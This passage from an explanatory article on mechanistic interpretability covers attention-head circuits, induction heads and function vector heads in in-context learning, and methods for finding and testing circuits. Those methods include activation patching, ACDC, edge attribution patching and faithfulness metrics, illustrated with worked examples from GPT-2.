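*Copy Suppression* (2023) uses the diagonal directly to study a head in GPT-2 small, an OpenAI language model with MLP layers. If the head suppresses whatever token it attends to, the diagonal entry should be the most negative one in each column. The paper tests this on real text, in cases where the head attended strongly to an earlier token. In 78.24 percent of them, that token was among the 10 that the head suppressed most. So a table computed from the weights can predict what a head does in a complete language model, though this table included the model's first MLP layer as well as the embedding.

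Copying can also be less literal. In somewhat larger models, Elhage and colleagues saw heads that copied the gender, number or tense of nearby words, which helps the model choose the right pronouns and verb forms.

### Does anyone understand a one-layer model?

With a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, each expanded table has about 2.5 billion entries. Twelve heads with two tables each have 60 billion entries in total, more than anyone could read.

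The tables contain much less information than their size suggests. *Paying Attention to Facts* (2025) explains that the rank of a head's OV table can't exceed the length of its value vector, because everything the head moves has to pass through that short vector. A table of rank 64 can be stored as two thin matrices with 6.4 million numbers in total. This makes calculations practical, since the eigenvalues of the huge table can be found from a 64-by-64 matrix. But 6.4 million numbers for one table of one head is still far too many to keep in mind.

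The numbers are also hard to compare. Adding the same amount to all the scores for one current token doesn't change its attention pattern, so a score of 5 may be high for one token and ordinary for another. A zero doesn't always mean that a connection is useless to the model, because another head may already do that job.

Elhage and colleagues claimed to understand the model only in the way someone can understand a large database and what it means to query it. They said there was "no longer any algorithmic mystery", but far too much for anyone to hold in their head. The first of these claims needs a qualification. Although the rule for computing the output is fully known, tokens compete, so the rule's consequences for a particular text can be hard to see from the tables.

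When a model's task is small enough, people can look at every part of the model. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024) displays every table of a model with one layer and one head as a heat map. The head attends more to larger numbers whatever the current token is, and it copies what it attends to. Position hardly matters, and the direct path is about 20 times weaker than typical differences in the head's output. A short description covers most of what this model does because its task is simple. But a model trained on ordinary text has to store a great many separate facts about words, and rewriting its weights doesn't reduce their number.

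### Layer normalization

Real transformers normalize the residual stream each time a layer reads from it. They subtract the mean of its coordinates, divide by the standard deviation, and apply a learned scale and offset. Elhage and colleagues left this step out of their equations. Everything except the division can be merged into neighbouring weights. The division scales all the paths through that point by the same number, so it doesn't change their relative sizes, but the number differs from token to token.

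This is a bigger problem when measuring the effect of removing a component. The standard deviation depends on the whole stream, so removing one head rescales the contributions of all the others. Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, measured the error in GPT-2 small. They estimated each head's direct effect on the logit of the correct next token with the scale held fixed, then found the true effect by removing the head's output and recomputing the scale. On average, the estimate differed from the true effect by 49 percent of the true effect's size.

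They also showed that GPT-2 can work without the division. They replaced the standard deviation with a fixed number in one place at a time and trained the model briefly after each change. This worked for all four sizes of GPT-2, up to 1.5 billion parameters, and raised the loss on a filtered test set by only 0.03 to 0.1. In the altered version of GPT-2 small, the error in the heads' estimated effects was zero. However, the largest altered model became far too confident on a few unusual texts. The altered models also differ from the originals, so a circuit found in an altered model still has to be checked in the original.

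### The missing MLP layers

MLP layers hold two thirds of a standard transformer's parameters. Elhage and colleagues thought their method could explain less than the remaining third, since many attention heads work together with MLP layers.

Path expansion stops at a neuron because the neuron is nonlinear. The rule a(b + c) = ab + ac doesn't hold for a function such as ReLU. With inputs of 3 and −2, the ReLU of the sum is 1, but the sum of the ReLUs is 3.

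The method still works on a neuron's input and output. In a one-layer model, the input expands into a direct term and a term for each head, which show how strongly each token excites the neuron directly or through that head. If no later layer follows, the neuron's effect on the logits is also a weighted sum. But these numbers help only if a researcher can tell what the neuron responds to. In models with several layers, heads can also build on the output of earlier heads, which produces the induction heads described in the next section.

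### From tokens to features

In July 2025 Olah revisited the framework in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates*, a collection of informal notes. In 2021 the team had no way to extract features that share neurons or dimensions, so they described heads in terms of tokens and eigenvalues. Olah restated the same ideas in terms of features. A copying head turns a feature that detects X into a "say X" feature, which makes the model produce X.

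This explains why the eigenvalue test worked. In very early layers, each token's embedding acts as a simple feature for that token, and in very late layers, each row of the unembedding matrix acts as the matching "say" feature. The expanded OV table is therefore part of a much larger table that covers all features, and in a copying head this part should be roughly diagonal. The explanation fits small models best. A head deep inside a large model could copy abstract features that match no single token, and the 2021 test might not detect it.

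Kamath and colleagues did the same for the QK circuit. If the residual stream at each position is a sum of features, the attention score between two positions is a sum over pairs of features, one from each position. Researchers can then list the pairs that contribute most. This is the 2021 expansion with learned features in place of tokens, plus a remainder that the features don't capture.

Other evidence suggests that a single head is often the wrong unit to study. In *Progress on Attention* (April 2025), Jermyn, Lindsey and colleagues trained a substitute for an attention layer of an 18-layer model and let each learned feature use a mixture of heads. When they restricted every feature to one head, the substitute usually needed two to four times as many active features to reach the same accuracy, and the features made less sense. They also found signs that where information moves (the QK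 circuit) is linked to what moves (the OV circuit), so studying the two circuits separately may miss something. They described these results as preliminary.

Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) reached a similar conclusion from the weights in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*. They split the weight matrices of a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters into many simple pieces, trained so that only a few matter for any given input. The pieces in attention layers typically spanned several heads. For example, one piece on the query side responds to some forms of verbs like "to be", and together with a piece on the key side it detects "it" followed by such a verb. The division into QK and OV circuits still holds in this analysis, but the division into heads mostly doesn't. The heads' outputs do add independently, as the 2021 algebra shows, but a model can still spread one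 job across several heads.

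## What is an induction head, and how much does it explain?

A head in the second layer of a transformer can use what first-layer heads wrote to the residual stream. Elhage and colleagues call this composition. It takes three forms, depending on whether the earlier head's output helps form the later head's queries (Q-composition), keys (K-composition) or values (V-composition).

Q- and K-composition change where the later head attends, while V-composition changes only what it moves. Two heads linked by V-composition therefore act like one extra head, which Elhage and colleagues call a virtual attention head. If both heads attend to the previous token, for example, the virtual head moves information two tokens forward. When the team removed the virtual heads' contributions from a two-layer model with its attention patterns frozen, the loss changed fairly little. K-composition mattered much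 more because the model's induction heads depended on it.

### Completing "Dursley"

Suppose a model splits "Dursley" into two tokens, "Durs" and "ley". The text has mentioned Mr Dursley and has now reached "Mrs Durs". An induction head attends to the token that followed the earlier "Durs" and predicts that "ley" will come next.

One head can't do this alone. Its attention score depends only on the current token and the token it might attend to, and the embedding of "ley" doesn't show that "Durs" came before it. A one-layer model could store "Durs" and "ley" as a common pair, but this wouldn't help with a name it had never seen.

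With two layers, a first-layer head can attend from each position to the one before and write down which token it found there. The second-layer head then compares the current token with these records:

| Token | Predecessor recorded at its position | Does the record match "Durs"? |
|---|---|---|
| Mr | (start of text) | no |
| Durs | Mr | no |
| ley | Durs | yes |
| and | ley | no |
| Mrs | and | no |
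| Durs (current) | Mrs | no |

If a match scores 6 and everything else scores 0, the softmax gives "ley" about 99 percent of the attention. The head's OV circuit, which determines what the head copies, then raises the logit for "ley". When there is no match, the induction heads that Elhage and colleagues studied attend to a special token at the start of the text and do nothing.

The same steps appear in the algebra. If the first head attends only to the previous token, and the other heads are left out, the stream at position j after the first layer is

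x_j = W_E t_j + W_O¹ W_V¹ W_E t_{j−1}

Here t_j is the token at position j, and the matrices marked 1 belong to the first head. With a query made from the current token t_i alone, the second head's score for position j is

t_iᵀ W_Eᵀ W_Qᵀ W_K W_E t_j + t_iᵀ W_Eᵀ W_Qᵀ W_K W_O¹ W_V¹ W_E t_{j−1}

The first term compares the current token with the token at j, and the second compares it with that token's predecessor. In an induction head, the second term must be large when the current token and the predecessor are the same. Elhage and colleagues tested this with eigenvalues, as they had tested copying. In every induction head they found, both the matching matrix in the second term and the copying matrix had strongly positive eigenvalues.

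### Why test it on random tokens?

Elhage and colleagues tested the heads on a sequence of tokens drawn at random from the vocabulary and repeated three times. They used random tokens because a model may have learned from other texts that "ley" follows "Durs", so attention patterns on a page of *Harry Potter* aren't enough to establish what a head does. The heads still attended to the token that had followed the current token's earlier occurrence.

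*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* defines an induction head by a test on a repeated sequence of random tokens. The head must attend to the token that followed the current token last time, and raise that token's logit. Knowing which words usually go together doesn't help on such a sequence. The test also rules out a simpler copying head, which attends to any earlier token that could plausibly come next. *Reading Without a Reader* (2026) measured the attention part of this definition in eight small open models. The best head in each model scored between 0.87 and 0.98, compared with about 0.01 for a random head.

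Different circuits can produce the behaviour that the test identifies. In GPT-2, Anthropic's researchers saw signs of a second mechanism, which uses Q-composition. In this mechanism, an earlier head finds the previous occurrence of the current token and copies its position. The induction head then uses that position to attend to the token that comes right after it.

### The corrected figure

Elhage and colleagues originally relied on an incorrect figure when they reported that the only significant kind of composition in their two-layer model was K-composition between a single first-layer head and some second-layer heads. They concluded from this that most of the other heads were roughly a collection of skip-trigrams.

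The researchers meant to measure composition by multiplying the two heads' matrices and taking the Frobenius norm, which is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. To save time, their software changed the order of the multiplication, which preserves eigenvalues but can change this norm. The result instead measured how much a later head's query used the same part of the stream that the earlier head had written to. Induction heads do this, so they stood out, while other kinds of composition did not show up.

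In the corrected figure, K-composition with the previous-token head is as important as before, but the model has more composition in total. Two of the induction heads also rely on a head that attends to the last several tokens. The correction therefore doesn't undermine the induction mechanism, but the claim that the rest of the model is mostly skip-trigrams is less certain. The eigenvalue test is also unaffected, because the faulty measure was a norm, which ignores sign, so it could not have favoured heads with positive eigenvalues over heads with negative ones.

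### The larger claim

In March 2022, Catherine Olsson and colleagues at Anthropic proposed in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* that induction heads might produce most in-context learning in transformers of any size.

"In-context learning" usually means few-shot learning, in which a model picks up a task from a few examples in its prompt. Olsson's team used a broader definition, that a model predicts later tokens better than earlier ones:

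in-context learning = loss at token 50 − loss at token 500

Most of this ability appears abruptly during training. In models with more than one layer, the difference was below 0.15 nats (the unit of loss when logarithms are natural) until they had trained on about 2.5 billion tokens. It reached about 0.4 by 5 billion tokens and stayed there. A gain of 0.4 nats means the correct token gets about 1.5 times as much probability on a typical prediction.

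Induction heads formed in the same window, and the overall loss curve had a visible bump. The team called this a phase change. On the opening of *Harry Potter*, models became much better at completing "The Dursleys" after its first appearance. They also became worse at predicting "Potter" in the first "Mrs Potter", because "Dursley" had followed "Mrs" both times before. Induction heads would cause both changes. One-layer models, which can't form induction heads, had no phase change.

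### Six lines of evidence

The team studied 34 models and graded its own evidence. These are the grades for the claim that induction heads account for most in-context learning:

| Evidence | Small attention-only models | Large models |
|---|---|---|
| Both appear at the same time in training | medium, correlational | medium, correlational |
| Changing the architecture shifts both together | medium, interventional | weak, interventional |
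| Switching off induction heads reduces in-context learning | strong, causal | not tested |
| Some induction heads also do abstract tasks | – | plausibility |
| The known mechanism should help prediction | weak, mechanistic | – |
| Large models resemble small ones | – | analogy |

Ablation provides the strongest evidence. In small attention-only models, induction heads seemed to produce nearly all in-context learning. In small models with MLP layers, the team considered its ablations only suggestive, because attention and MLP layers may produce in-context learning together.

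For the second line of evidence, the team gave each head a learned number s between 0 and 1 and replaced its key at position j with

s × k_j + (1 − s) × k_{j−1}

This lets a head match on a token's predecessor without help from an earlier layer. With this change, one-layer models developed in-context learning, and two-layer models developed it sooner. So ordinary one-layer models probably don't develop it because they can't match on the predecessor, though larger models could also use other mechanisms.

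The abstract examples come from a model with 13 billion parameters. One head that passed the random-token test also tracked a sentence across English, French and German, attending to the word whose translation should come next. Another handled lines such as "July lion: 0" and "blue cherry: 3", where the number depends on the kinds of words. It put about 65 percent of its attention on earlier lines of the right kind. These examples show that induction heads can do more than copy literally, but a few chosen heads can't show how much of the model's in-context learning works this way.

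For large models, then, the evidence is mostly about timing. Olsson and colleagues had only 14 or 15 snapshots of each large model's training, so two changes could look simultaneous when they weren't. They also suggested a confound. The phase change might be the point at which a model first learns to combine heads across layers, and induction heads might be only one result of that.

Another of their findings raises doubts about the in-context learning score. After the phase change, a two-layer model scored about the same as the 13-billion-parameter model. The larger model predicted better throughout the text, but it gained most of its advantage within the first ten tokens. Large models are far better than tiny ones at learning tasks from examples, so the score can't be a good measure of that skill.

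### Why do induction heads appear suddenly?

In *What needs to go right for an induction head?* (2024), Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues trained two-layer attention-only models on a small artificial task. Each input contained two pictures of handwritten characters with random labels, then one of the characters again, and the model had to give its label. Accuracy stayed near 50 percent for a long time and then rose abruptly to almost 100 percent.

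The team split the circuit into three parts: recording the previous token, matching the current token against those records, and copying the label. They then supplied some parts ready-made throughout training and let the model learn the rest. The loss fell smoothly when the model had only one part to learn, and the sudden change appeared when it had to learn several together.

A product of three numbers behaves similarly. Raising one number from 0.1 to 0.2 adds only 0.001 to the product if the other two are 0.1, but 0.081 if they are 0.9. During training, improving any one part therefore helps little until the others work. The timing of the jump depends on the data, since more kinds of characters slowed the learning of the matching part and more labels slowed the copying part.

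Singh and colleagues also found redundancy among the model's several induction heads, which makes ablation hard to interpret. The model scored about 98 percent both with the strongest head switched off and with that head as the only one left on in the second layer.

### Function vector heads

An induction head that copies literally can't explain every few-shot task. Given "hot: cold, tall: short, big:", a model should answer "small", which isn't in the prompt. Two research groups independently found that some heads carry a compact representation of the task, called a function vector. Adding the vector for antonyms can make a model produce antonyms without any examples.

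To find these heads, researchers shuffle the answers in the prompt, so that "hot" goes with "short" and "tall" with "cold". They replace one head's output with its average over intact antonym prompts and check whether the right answer becomes more likely.

Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, compared induction heads with heads that carry function vectors in 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters. They took the top 2 percent of heads on each measure. The two groups had no heads in common in seven models and overlapped by 5 to 15 percent in the other five. But the scores were correlated, so removing the strongest induction heads also removes some heads that carry function vectors.

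Yin and Steinhardt therefore repeated the ablations while keeping the top heads of the other kind intact. In models with more than a billion parameters, removing induction heads now hurt few-shot accuracy about as little as removing random heads, while removing function vector heads still hurt it badly. On Olsson's measure, the drop in loss between tokens 50 and 500, induction heads mattered more than function vector heads in all but the smaller models, though the difference shrank as models got larger. Much of the apparent conflict with the 2022 results arises because few-shot accuracy and this drop in loss are both called in-context learning.

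Yin and Steinhardt suggest that induction heads, the simpler mechanism, may still help function vector heads to form. In the Pythia models, whose training snapshots are public, induction heads appeared around step 1,000 of 143,000 and function vector heads around step 16,000. Many of the function vector heads had first behaved like induction heads, while heads that ended as induction heads had never had high function vector scores. But the order in which the heads appeared can't show that induction heads are necessary for function vector heads to form.

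### Training a model not to copy

Şahin, Feucht and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying*, tested this by training a billion-parameter model while ignoring its errors wherever an induction head could have supplied the next token, which was 31.7 percent of the text. After 5,000 steps, the model completed repeated random sequences correctly 13.3 percent of the time, compared with 93.7 percent for a model trained normally. A third model, trained with the same number of tokens ignored at random, scored 93.5 percent, so the loss of training signal alone doesn't explain the drop.

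The sudden change disappeared, but few-shot learning remained. On 34 tasks whose answers require more than copying, the altered model averaged 19.5 percent and the ordinary one 20.6 percent. When the team removed examples that happened to contain the right answer, the altered model scored higher, at 22.1 percent compared with 15.1 percent. Both models became capable of few-shot learning at similar times.

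This is good evidence that few-shot learning of this kind doesn't need the phase change. Some heads in the altered model still attended in the induction pattern, though most of the strongest ones no longer promoted the token they attended to, so the result doesn't show that a model can do without induction entirely. The sudden jump on Olsson's measure, which first suggested a general mechanism, was mostly a jump in copying, since Şahin and colleagues found no such jump in the ordinary model once they left out tokens that copying could predict.

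In *Induction Signatures Are Not Enough*, Sabry and Belz (2025) gave models with up to a billion parameters extra practice at copying by mixing repeated random snippets into their training text. Induction heads became more active, but few-shot results didn't consistently improve. Yet removing the top induction heads did more harm than removing random ones, especially in models trained only on natural text. Some of that harm could come from induction heads that also carry function vectors, an overlap that Yin and Steinhardt controlled for.

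The importance of induction heads also depends on how a model gets its layers. Kapl, Maile and colleagues (2026), in *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models*, studied models of up to 3 billion parameters that either started shallow and grew by duplicating layers or ran the same layers several times. Removing induction heads reduced few-shot performance more in these models than in a standard one, though function vector heads remained important. The relative importance of the two kinds of head may therefore differ between standard transformers and other designs.

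The rival explanation is also incomplete. In *Function-Vector Heads Are Two Populations*, Wang (2026) found that some candidate function vector heads support the right answer and others suppress it. Removing the suppressing heads raised accuracy by 2.4 to 6.8 percentage points across two kinds of rule-following task and three Pythia models. In one case, removing either group had a clear effect, but removing both had almost none because the effects cancelled. When ablating a whole group of heads has no effect, opposing effects within the group may be cancelling in the same way.

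### What researchers now accept

The two-head mechanism and its causal role in in-context learning are well established in small attention-only models. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field, says that the process becomes more complex in larger models with MLP layers, but that the core principle of using earlier matches to retrieve what followed them still holds.

It is less clear how much attention heads contribute in those models. *Reading Without a Reader* switched off the strongest induction head in its small open models and measured how well they completed copied text. The effect was clear in three of them and weak or undetectable in the GPT-2 family. Switching off the MLP layer at the same depth often had an equal or larger effect. In the smallest Pythia model, it lowered the score by 2.16, compared with 1.41 for the head.

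It is still plausible that induction heads produce most in-context learning when a model predicts later tokens in a text, where much of the gain comes from repeated text. For few-shot tasks in standard models above a billion parameters, the evidence is against this claim. Researchers do not yet know whether function vector heads can develop without induction heads, or how either kind works with MLP layers.

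## How are circuits found in a language model, and how are they tested?

Researchers found function vector heads by copying activations from intact prompts into prompts with shuffled answers. This is a kind of activation patching, the main tool for finding circuits in language models. It tests whether a component causes a behaviour by replacing the component's activation with its activation on a different input. Other names for the technique include causal tracing, interchange intervention and resample ablation (Heimersheim and Nanda, *How to use and interpret activation patching*, 2024).

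### Patching, worked by hand

*PatchLens* (2026) illustrates the technique with two prompts. A model completes "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris" and "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome". Call the first prompt clean and the second corrupted. The experiment takes three runs:

1. Run the model on the clean prompt and save its activations.
2. Run it on the corrupted prompt.
3. Run it on the corrupted prompt again, but replace one activation with the saved one from the clean run.

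Let m be the logit for "Paris" minus the logit for "Rome". *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026) uses the common normalized score:

restored = (m_patched − m_corrupted) / (m_clean − m_corrupted)

Suppose m is 4 on the clean prompt, −3 on the corrupted one and 2.25 after the patch. The score is 5.25 / 7 = 0.75, so patching this one activation restores three quarters of the difference. A score of 0 means the patch had no effect. The score can exceed 1 or fall below 0.

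Patching detects only what differs between the two prompts. The answer to both prompts here is a city, so a head that makes the model name a city would have nearly the same activation in both runs and score near zero, even if the model can't answer without it.

Researchers can also patch in the opposite direction, from the corrupted run into the clean one, and the two directions can give different results. If either of two heads can supply the answer alone, restoring one is enough to bring back "Paris", but corrupting one doesn't change the answer. If the model needs both heads, the results are reversed.

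Testing one component at a time misses some interactions between components. *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?* (2026) calculates how many in an idealized case, where the output is a polynomial in the components' activations with terms up to the third degree. With two components, x and y, such a polynomial has ten terms. Patching one component at a time can't detect the three terms that multiply different components (xy, x²y and xy²), which make up 30 percent of the total. With five components, the share is 71.4 percent.

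Zero ablation is cruder than patching because it removes a component's entire output, including any part that is the same for every prompt, which later layers may rely on. Mean ablation replaces an activation with its average over a set of prompts, which removes only what varies between them.

Direct logit attribution measures how much each component adds directly to the output logits, without changing the model. The final residual stream is a sum of the components' outputs, so a researcher can multiply one head's output by the unembedding vectors for "Paris" and "Rome" to see how much it adds to each logit. The method takes little compute, but it doesn't measure the effect a head has by changing where a later head attends.

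### Who got the drink?

In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) used patching to explain how GPT-2 small completes a sentence like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The answer is "Mary", the indirect object, so the task is called indirect object identification (IOI). Across 100,000 sentences that the team generated from 15 templates, GPT-2 small gave the right name a higher logit than the wrong one 99.3 percent of the time, and the average difference was 3.56.

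The corrupted sentences had the same templates but three different names. With no repeated name, they have no single right answer.

A person could solve the task by listing the names, crossing out the one that appears twice and giving the one that is left. Wang and colleagues found that 26 of the model's 144 attention heads do roughly this:

| Class | Number of heads | Role |
|---|---|---|
| Previous token | 2 | Record, at the token after the first "John", that "John" came before it |
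| Duplicate token | 3 | At the second "John", attend to the first and signal the repetition |
| Induction | 4 | Signal the same thing by attending to the token after the first "John" |
| S-inhibition (S for subject) | 4 | At the last token, steer the name movers away from "John" |
| Name mover | 3 | At the last token, attend to "Mary" and copy it |
| Negative name mover | 2 | Attend to names but lower their logits |
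| Backup name mover | 8 | Copy "Mary" if the name movers are off |

The team worked backward from the logits to find the heads, using a variant of patching called path patching. Ordinary patching of a head affects everything downstream of it, while path patching changes only what one head sends directly to another and keeps the original outputs of all the other heads.

Only a few heads in the last layers had a large direct effect on the logits. Three of them attended strongly to "Mary" and increased that name's lead. To check whether these heads copy names in general, the team calculated the logits each would produce if it attended only to a given name. That name's logit was among the top five more than 95 percent of the time, compared with less than 20 percent for an average head.

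Wang and colleagues next used path patching to look for heads that affect the name movers' queries, and found the four S-inhibition heads. These heads could be passing on the name "John" or the position where it first appeared. To test this, they built sentences that reversed one signal but not the other, and patched in the S-inhibition heads' outputs from those sentences. Reversing the name signal reduced the average lead from 3.55 to 1.77. Reversing the position signal reduced it to −0.99, so "John" now scored higher on average. The heads therefore mostly pass on the position.

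The induction heads help to produce that pointer, so a head's role in a particular circuit can differ from the one it is best known for. Induction heads are usually described as predicting the token that followed an earlier occurrence of the current token, but here their output affects which positions later heads avoid attending to.

The explanation covers only attention heads, and the team leaves all the MLP layers on when running the circuit. Switching off every MLP layer after the first made the model score the wrong name higher than the correct one, by 1.1 on average, so part of the computation remains unexplained.

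### The backup heads

When Wang and colleagues switched off all three name movers, the correct name's lead over the other name fell by only 5 percent, although they had expected the model to fail. Other heads that had contributed little now copied the correct name, and the team labelled eight of them backup name movers. Before the name movers were switched off, four of the eight had behaved much like them, while the other four had attended to "John", either as well as the correct name or instead of it.

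The team guessed that the backups come from dropout, a training technique that randomly switches off parts of a network, but did not test this. Because of the backups, someone who relied on ablation alone would have concluded that the name movers hardly matter.

### Faithfulness, completeness and minimality

Wang and colleagues proposed three tests for a circuit.

**Faithfulness** is how closely the circuit's performance matches the whole model's. To measure it, the team replaced the output of every head outside the circuit with its average over the three-name sentences. The circuit's lead was about 3.10, or 87 percent of the full model's 3.56. But a smaller circuit of 13 heads, without the negative and backup heads, was about as faithful, so this test can't show whether a circuit includes everything the model uses.

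A circuit passes the **completeness** test if it still matches the model after the same heads are removed from both. If the circuit lacks a backup mechanism that the model has, removing the main mechanism will stop the circuit from working but not the model. A set of 26 heads has about 67 million subsets, so the team tested only some of them. Removing random subsets or whole classes of heads produced only small differences between the circuit and the model. A search that kept adding heads to widen the gap found differences of up to 3.09, nearly as large as the model's original lead. The circuit is therefore incomplete, and because the worst subsets mixed heads from several classes, it isn't clear what is missing.

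**Minimality** means that every head in the circuit is needed. Because of the redundancy, removing a head may matter only once others are gone. For example, with the other three S-inhibition heads removed, removing the fourth cut the lead from 1.01 to 0.24. For every head, removal changed the lead by at least 1 percent of its original value in some such test, though for two backup heads the change was only from 0.45 to 0.41.

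The circuit also helped researchers predict which inputs would make the model fail. If GPT-2 small excludes a name because it appears twice, repeating the correct answer, "Mary", should cause errors. Adding a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" raised the rate at which the model preferred the wrong name from 0.7 to 23.4 percent. An extra sentence about "John" had no such effect. The team acknowledged that someone could have thought of this trick without knowing the circuit, but the prediction was still successful.

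### Automating the search

In *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023), Arthur Conmy and colleagues automated the patching experiments with an algorithm called ACDC. It treats the model as a graph whose nodes are heads and MLP layers and whose edges carry one node's output to another. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026) compares the process to removing unneeded cables from a tangle.

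ACDC starts at the output and works back towards the input. At each edge, it substitutes the value from a corrupted prompt and measures how much the model's output changes. If the change is below a chosen threshold, ACDC permanently removes the edge. The remaining edges form the circuit.

In one test, GPT-2 small had to complete sentences like "The war lasted from the year 1973 to the year 19" with a later year. According to *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026), ACDC kept 68 of about 32,000 edges, and these included all five types of component that researchers had found by hand. But redundancy is a problem here too. If either of two edges is enough, ACDC removes whichever it tests first and then has to keep the other, so the finished circuit includes only one of them.

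Testing every edge separately is also slow. Attribution patching estimates all the effects at once from derivatives, much as Schwettmann and colleagues did for GPT-J's neurons:

estimated effect = (a_corrupted − a_clean) × ∂m/∂a

Here a is an activation and m is the score of interest. The version for edges is called edge attribution patching, or EAP.

The estimate assumes that the effect follows a straight line. Suppose m = ReLU(a), and a changes from −1 to 3. The derivative at −1 is zero, so the estimated effect is zero, but m rises by 3. EAP-IG (IG stands for "integrated gradients") averages the derivative over several points between the two values. In this example, the slope is 0 for the first quarter of the distance and 1 for the rest, so the average slope is 0.75. Multiplying it by the change in a, which is 4, gives the correct effect of 3.

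*CircuitKIT* (2026) timed several methods on the IOI task in GPT-2 small. EAP took 66 seconds, including the evaluation, while ACDC took 3,322.

A third approach, edge pruning, gives each edge an adjustable weight and trains the weights to remove as many edges as possible. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* reports that edge pruning found circuits in GPT-2 that were as faithful as those from ACDC or EAP but had fewer than half as many edges. Researchers have also applied the method to a model with 13 billion parameters.

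### Does the score measure the circuit or the test?

A high faithfulness score is weak evidence about a circuit if the score depends heavily on how researchers remove the rest of the model. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust*, identified six choices in how to remove components. These include whether to remove nodes or edges, what to put in their place, and whether to remove them at every token position. Seven earlier studies each made a different combination of these choices.

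Miller and colleagues then varied these choices when testing the IOI circuit. The original method gave a score of 87 percent, while other methods gave scores above 100 percent or below zero. The original method removed nodes, although Wang and colleagues had described their circuit in terms of edges. Removing edges instead raised the score.

The result also depends on whether the leads are averaged before or after dividing. If the full model's lead is 4 on one sentence and 0.1 on another, while the circuit's is 3 and 1, dividing the circuit's average lead by the model's gives 98 percent. Calculating a percentage for each sentence and then averaging gives about 538 percent, because the model's lead on the second sentence is so small.

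The choice of ablation partly defines the task a circuit is tested on, so two reasonable methods can give different answers. Suppose the model has to complete a sentence with the right name. Replacing the activations outside the circuit with zeros removes all the information they carry, so the circuit must include whatever makes the model output a name at all. Replacing them with averages from similar sentences preserves the information that a name comes next, so the circuit only has to choose the right one.

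Miller and colleagues supported this with tiny transformers that researchers had compiled from a known program instead of training. One connection in such a model carried only the positions of the tokens, which are the same for every input. A circuit therefore needs that connection when ablation sets the connection's value to zero, but not when ablation replaces it with the value from another input. Once they used the same kind of ablation to define the true circuit and to search for it, all three search methods they tried recovered it perfectly.

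This reply is good on the choice of ablation, but it doesn't explain why scores vary between sentences. Even with a fixed method, the IOI circuit's score varied widely, reaching tens of thousands of percent on a few sentences. The circuit matches the model on average but not on many individual sentences.

The choice of sentences matters as well. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) used EAP to find IOI circuits with 5 percent of GPT-2's edges. It compared sentences that begin "Mary and John" with ones that begin "John and Mary", with "Mary" as the answer in both. The circuit found on the first kind scored −0.12 on its own kind and 0.20 on the second, higher than the 0.12 scored by the circuit found on the second kind. None of these small circuits was faithful, so the scores reflect how EAP performs at that size as much as they reflect the task.

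A faithfulness score can also lead researchers to choose the worse of two circuits. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (2026) compared circuits of the same size found by the same method. In some pairs, the circuit with the better faithfulness score did worse on new prompts. For one method tested with zero ablation, the performance gap in these pairs averaged 11.75 percentage points.

### Published circuits under stricter tests

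Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, turned the idea of a perfect circuit into three statistical tests:

- **Equivalence:** the circuit and the full model should be about equally likely to outscore each other on a given prompt.
- **Independence:** with the circuit removed, what is left should perform in a way unrelated to how the full model performs.
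- **Minimality:** removing any edge should matter more than removing an edge from a path added at random.

Two circuits in compiled transformers passed all three tests. An induction circuit in a small trained transformer passed the independence and minimality tests, and a circuit that completes Python documentation passed only the minimality test. The IOI circuit and the circuit for later years, both in GPT-2 small, failed all three.

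Shi and colleagues describe these tests as stringent. A circuit that recovers 87 percent of the model's lead will probably score below the model on most prompts, so it is unlikely to pass the equivalence test. In an easier comparison, the two GPT-2 circuits were significantly more faithful than random circuits with up to 90 percent of the model's edges. The published circuits are therefore inexact but far better than chance.

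Failing the minimality test is more useful, because it shows how to improve a circuit. Shi and colleagues could remove about 20 percent of the edges in the IOI circuit and about half of those in the later-years circuit with little loss of faithfulness. This doesn't contradict the earlier minimality result, because Wang and colleagues tested heads rather than edges and looked for situations in which each head would matter.

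The results of a circuit test can depend on the ablation method. When Shi and colleagues replaced activations with ones from corrupted prompts, removing the whole model oddly did less damage than removing only the indirect object identification (IOI) circuit. This effect disappeared when they used zero ablation, which sets activations to zero.

### Can several circuits explain one behaviour?

Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, studied a network small enough that they could check every possible circuit. It had two hidden layers of three neurons and computed XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1. They found 85 different circuits that always gave the right answer. They then interpreted each neuron as a logic gate, such as AND or OR, and found an average of about 536 consistent interpretations per circuit, for a total of 45,543 explanations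 of the network.

As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000. Selecting for the simplest circuit still left more than one candidate. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number of explanations, but only up to four gates.

The result may not carry over to language models, which have different structures and must use the same parts for many tasks. Méloux and colleagues acknowledge this but think anyone who expects the problem to disappear in larger networks should explain why. They also trained a larger network to tell handwritten zeros from ones and found 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers alone.

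Another reply is that an explanation doesn't have to be unique to be useful. It may be enough that people can use it to predict and change the model's behavior. This is reasonable for someone who wants to control a model, but less so for someone who wants to know which algorithm it runs.

The count of 85 also depends on a weak requirement, since each circuit only had to give the right outputs by itself. If a network has two copies of a mechanism, each copy meets this requirement, but the completeness test of Wang and colleagues would reject each one because the model uses both together. Stricter tests should therefore rule out many of the circuits, though they wouldn't settle how to interpret the neurons in the rest.

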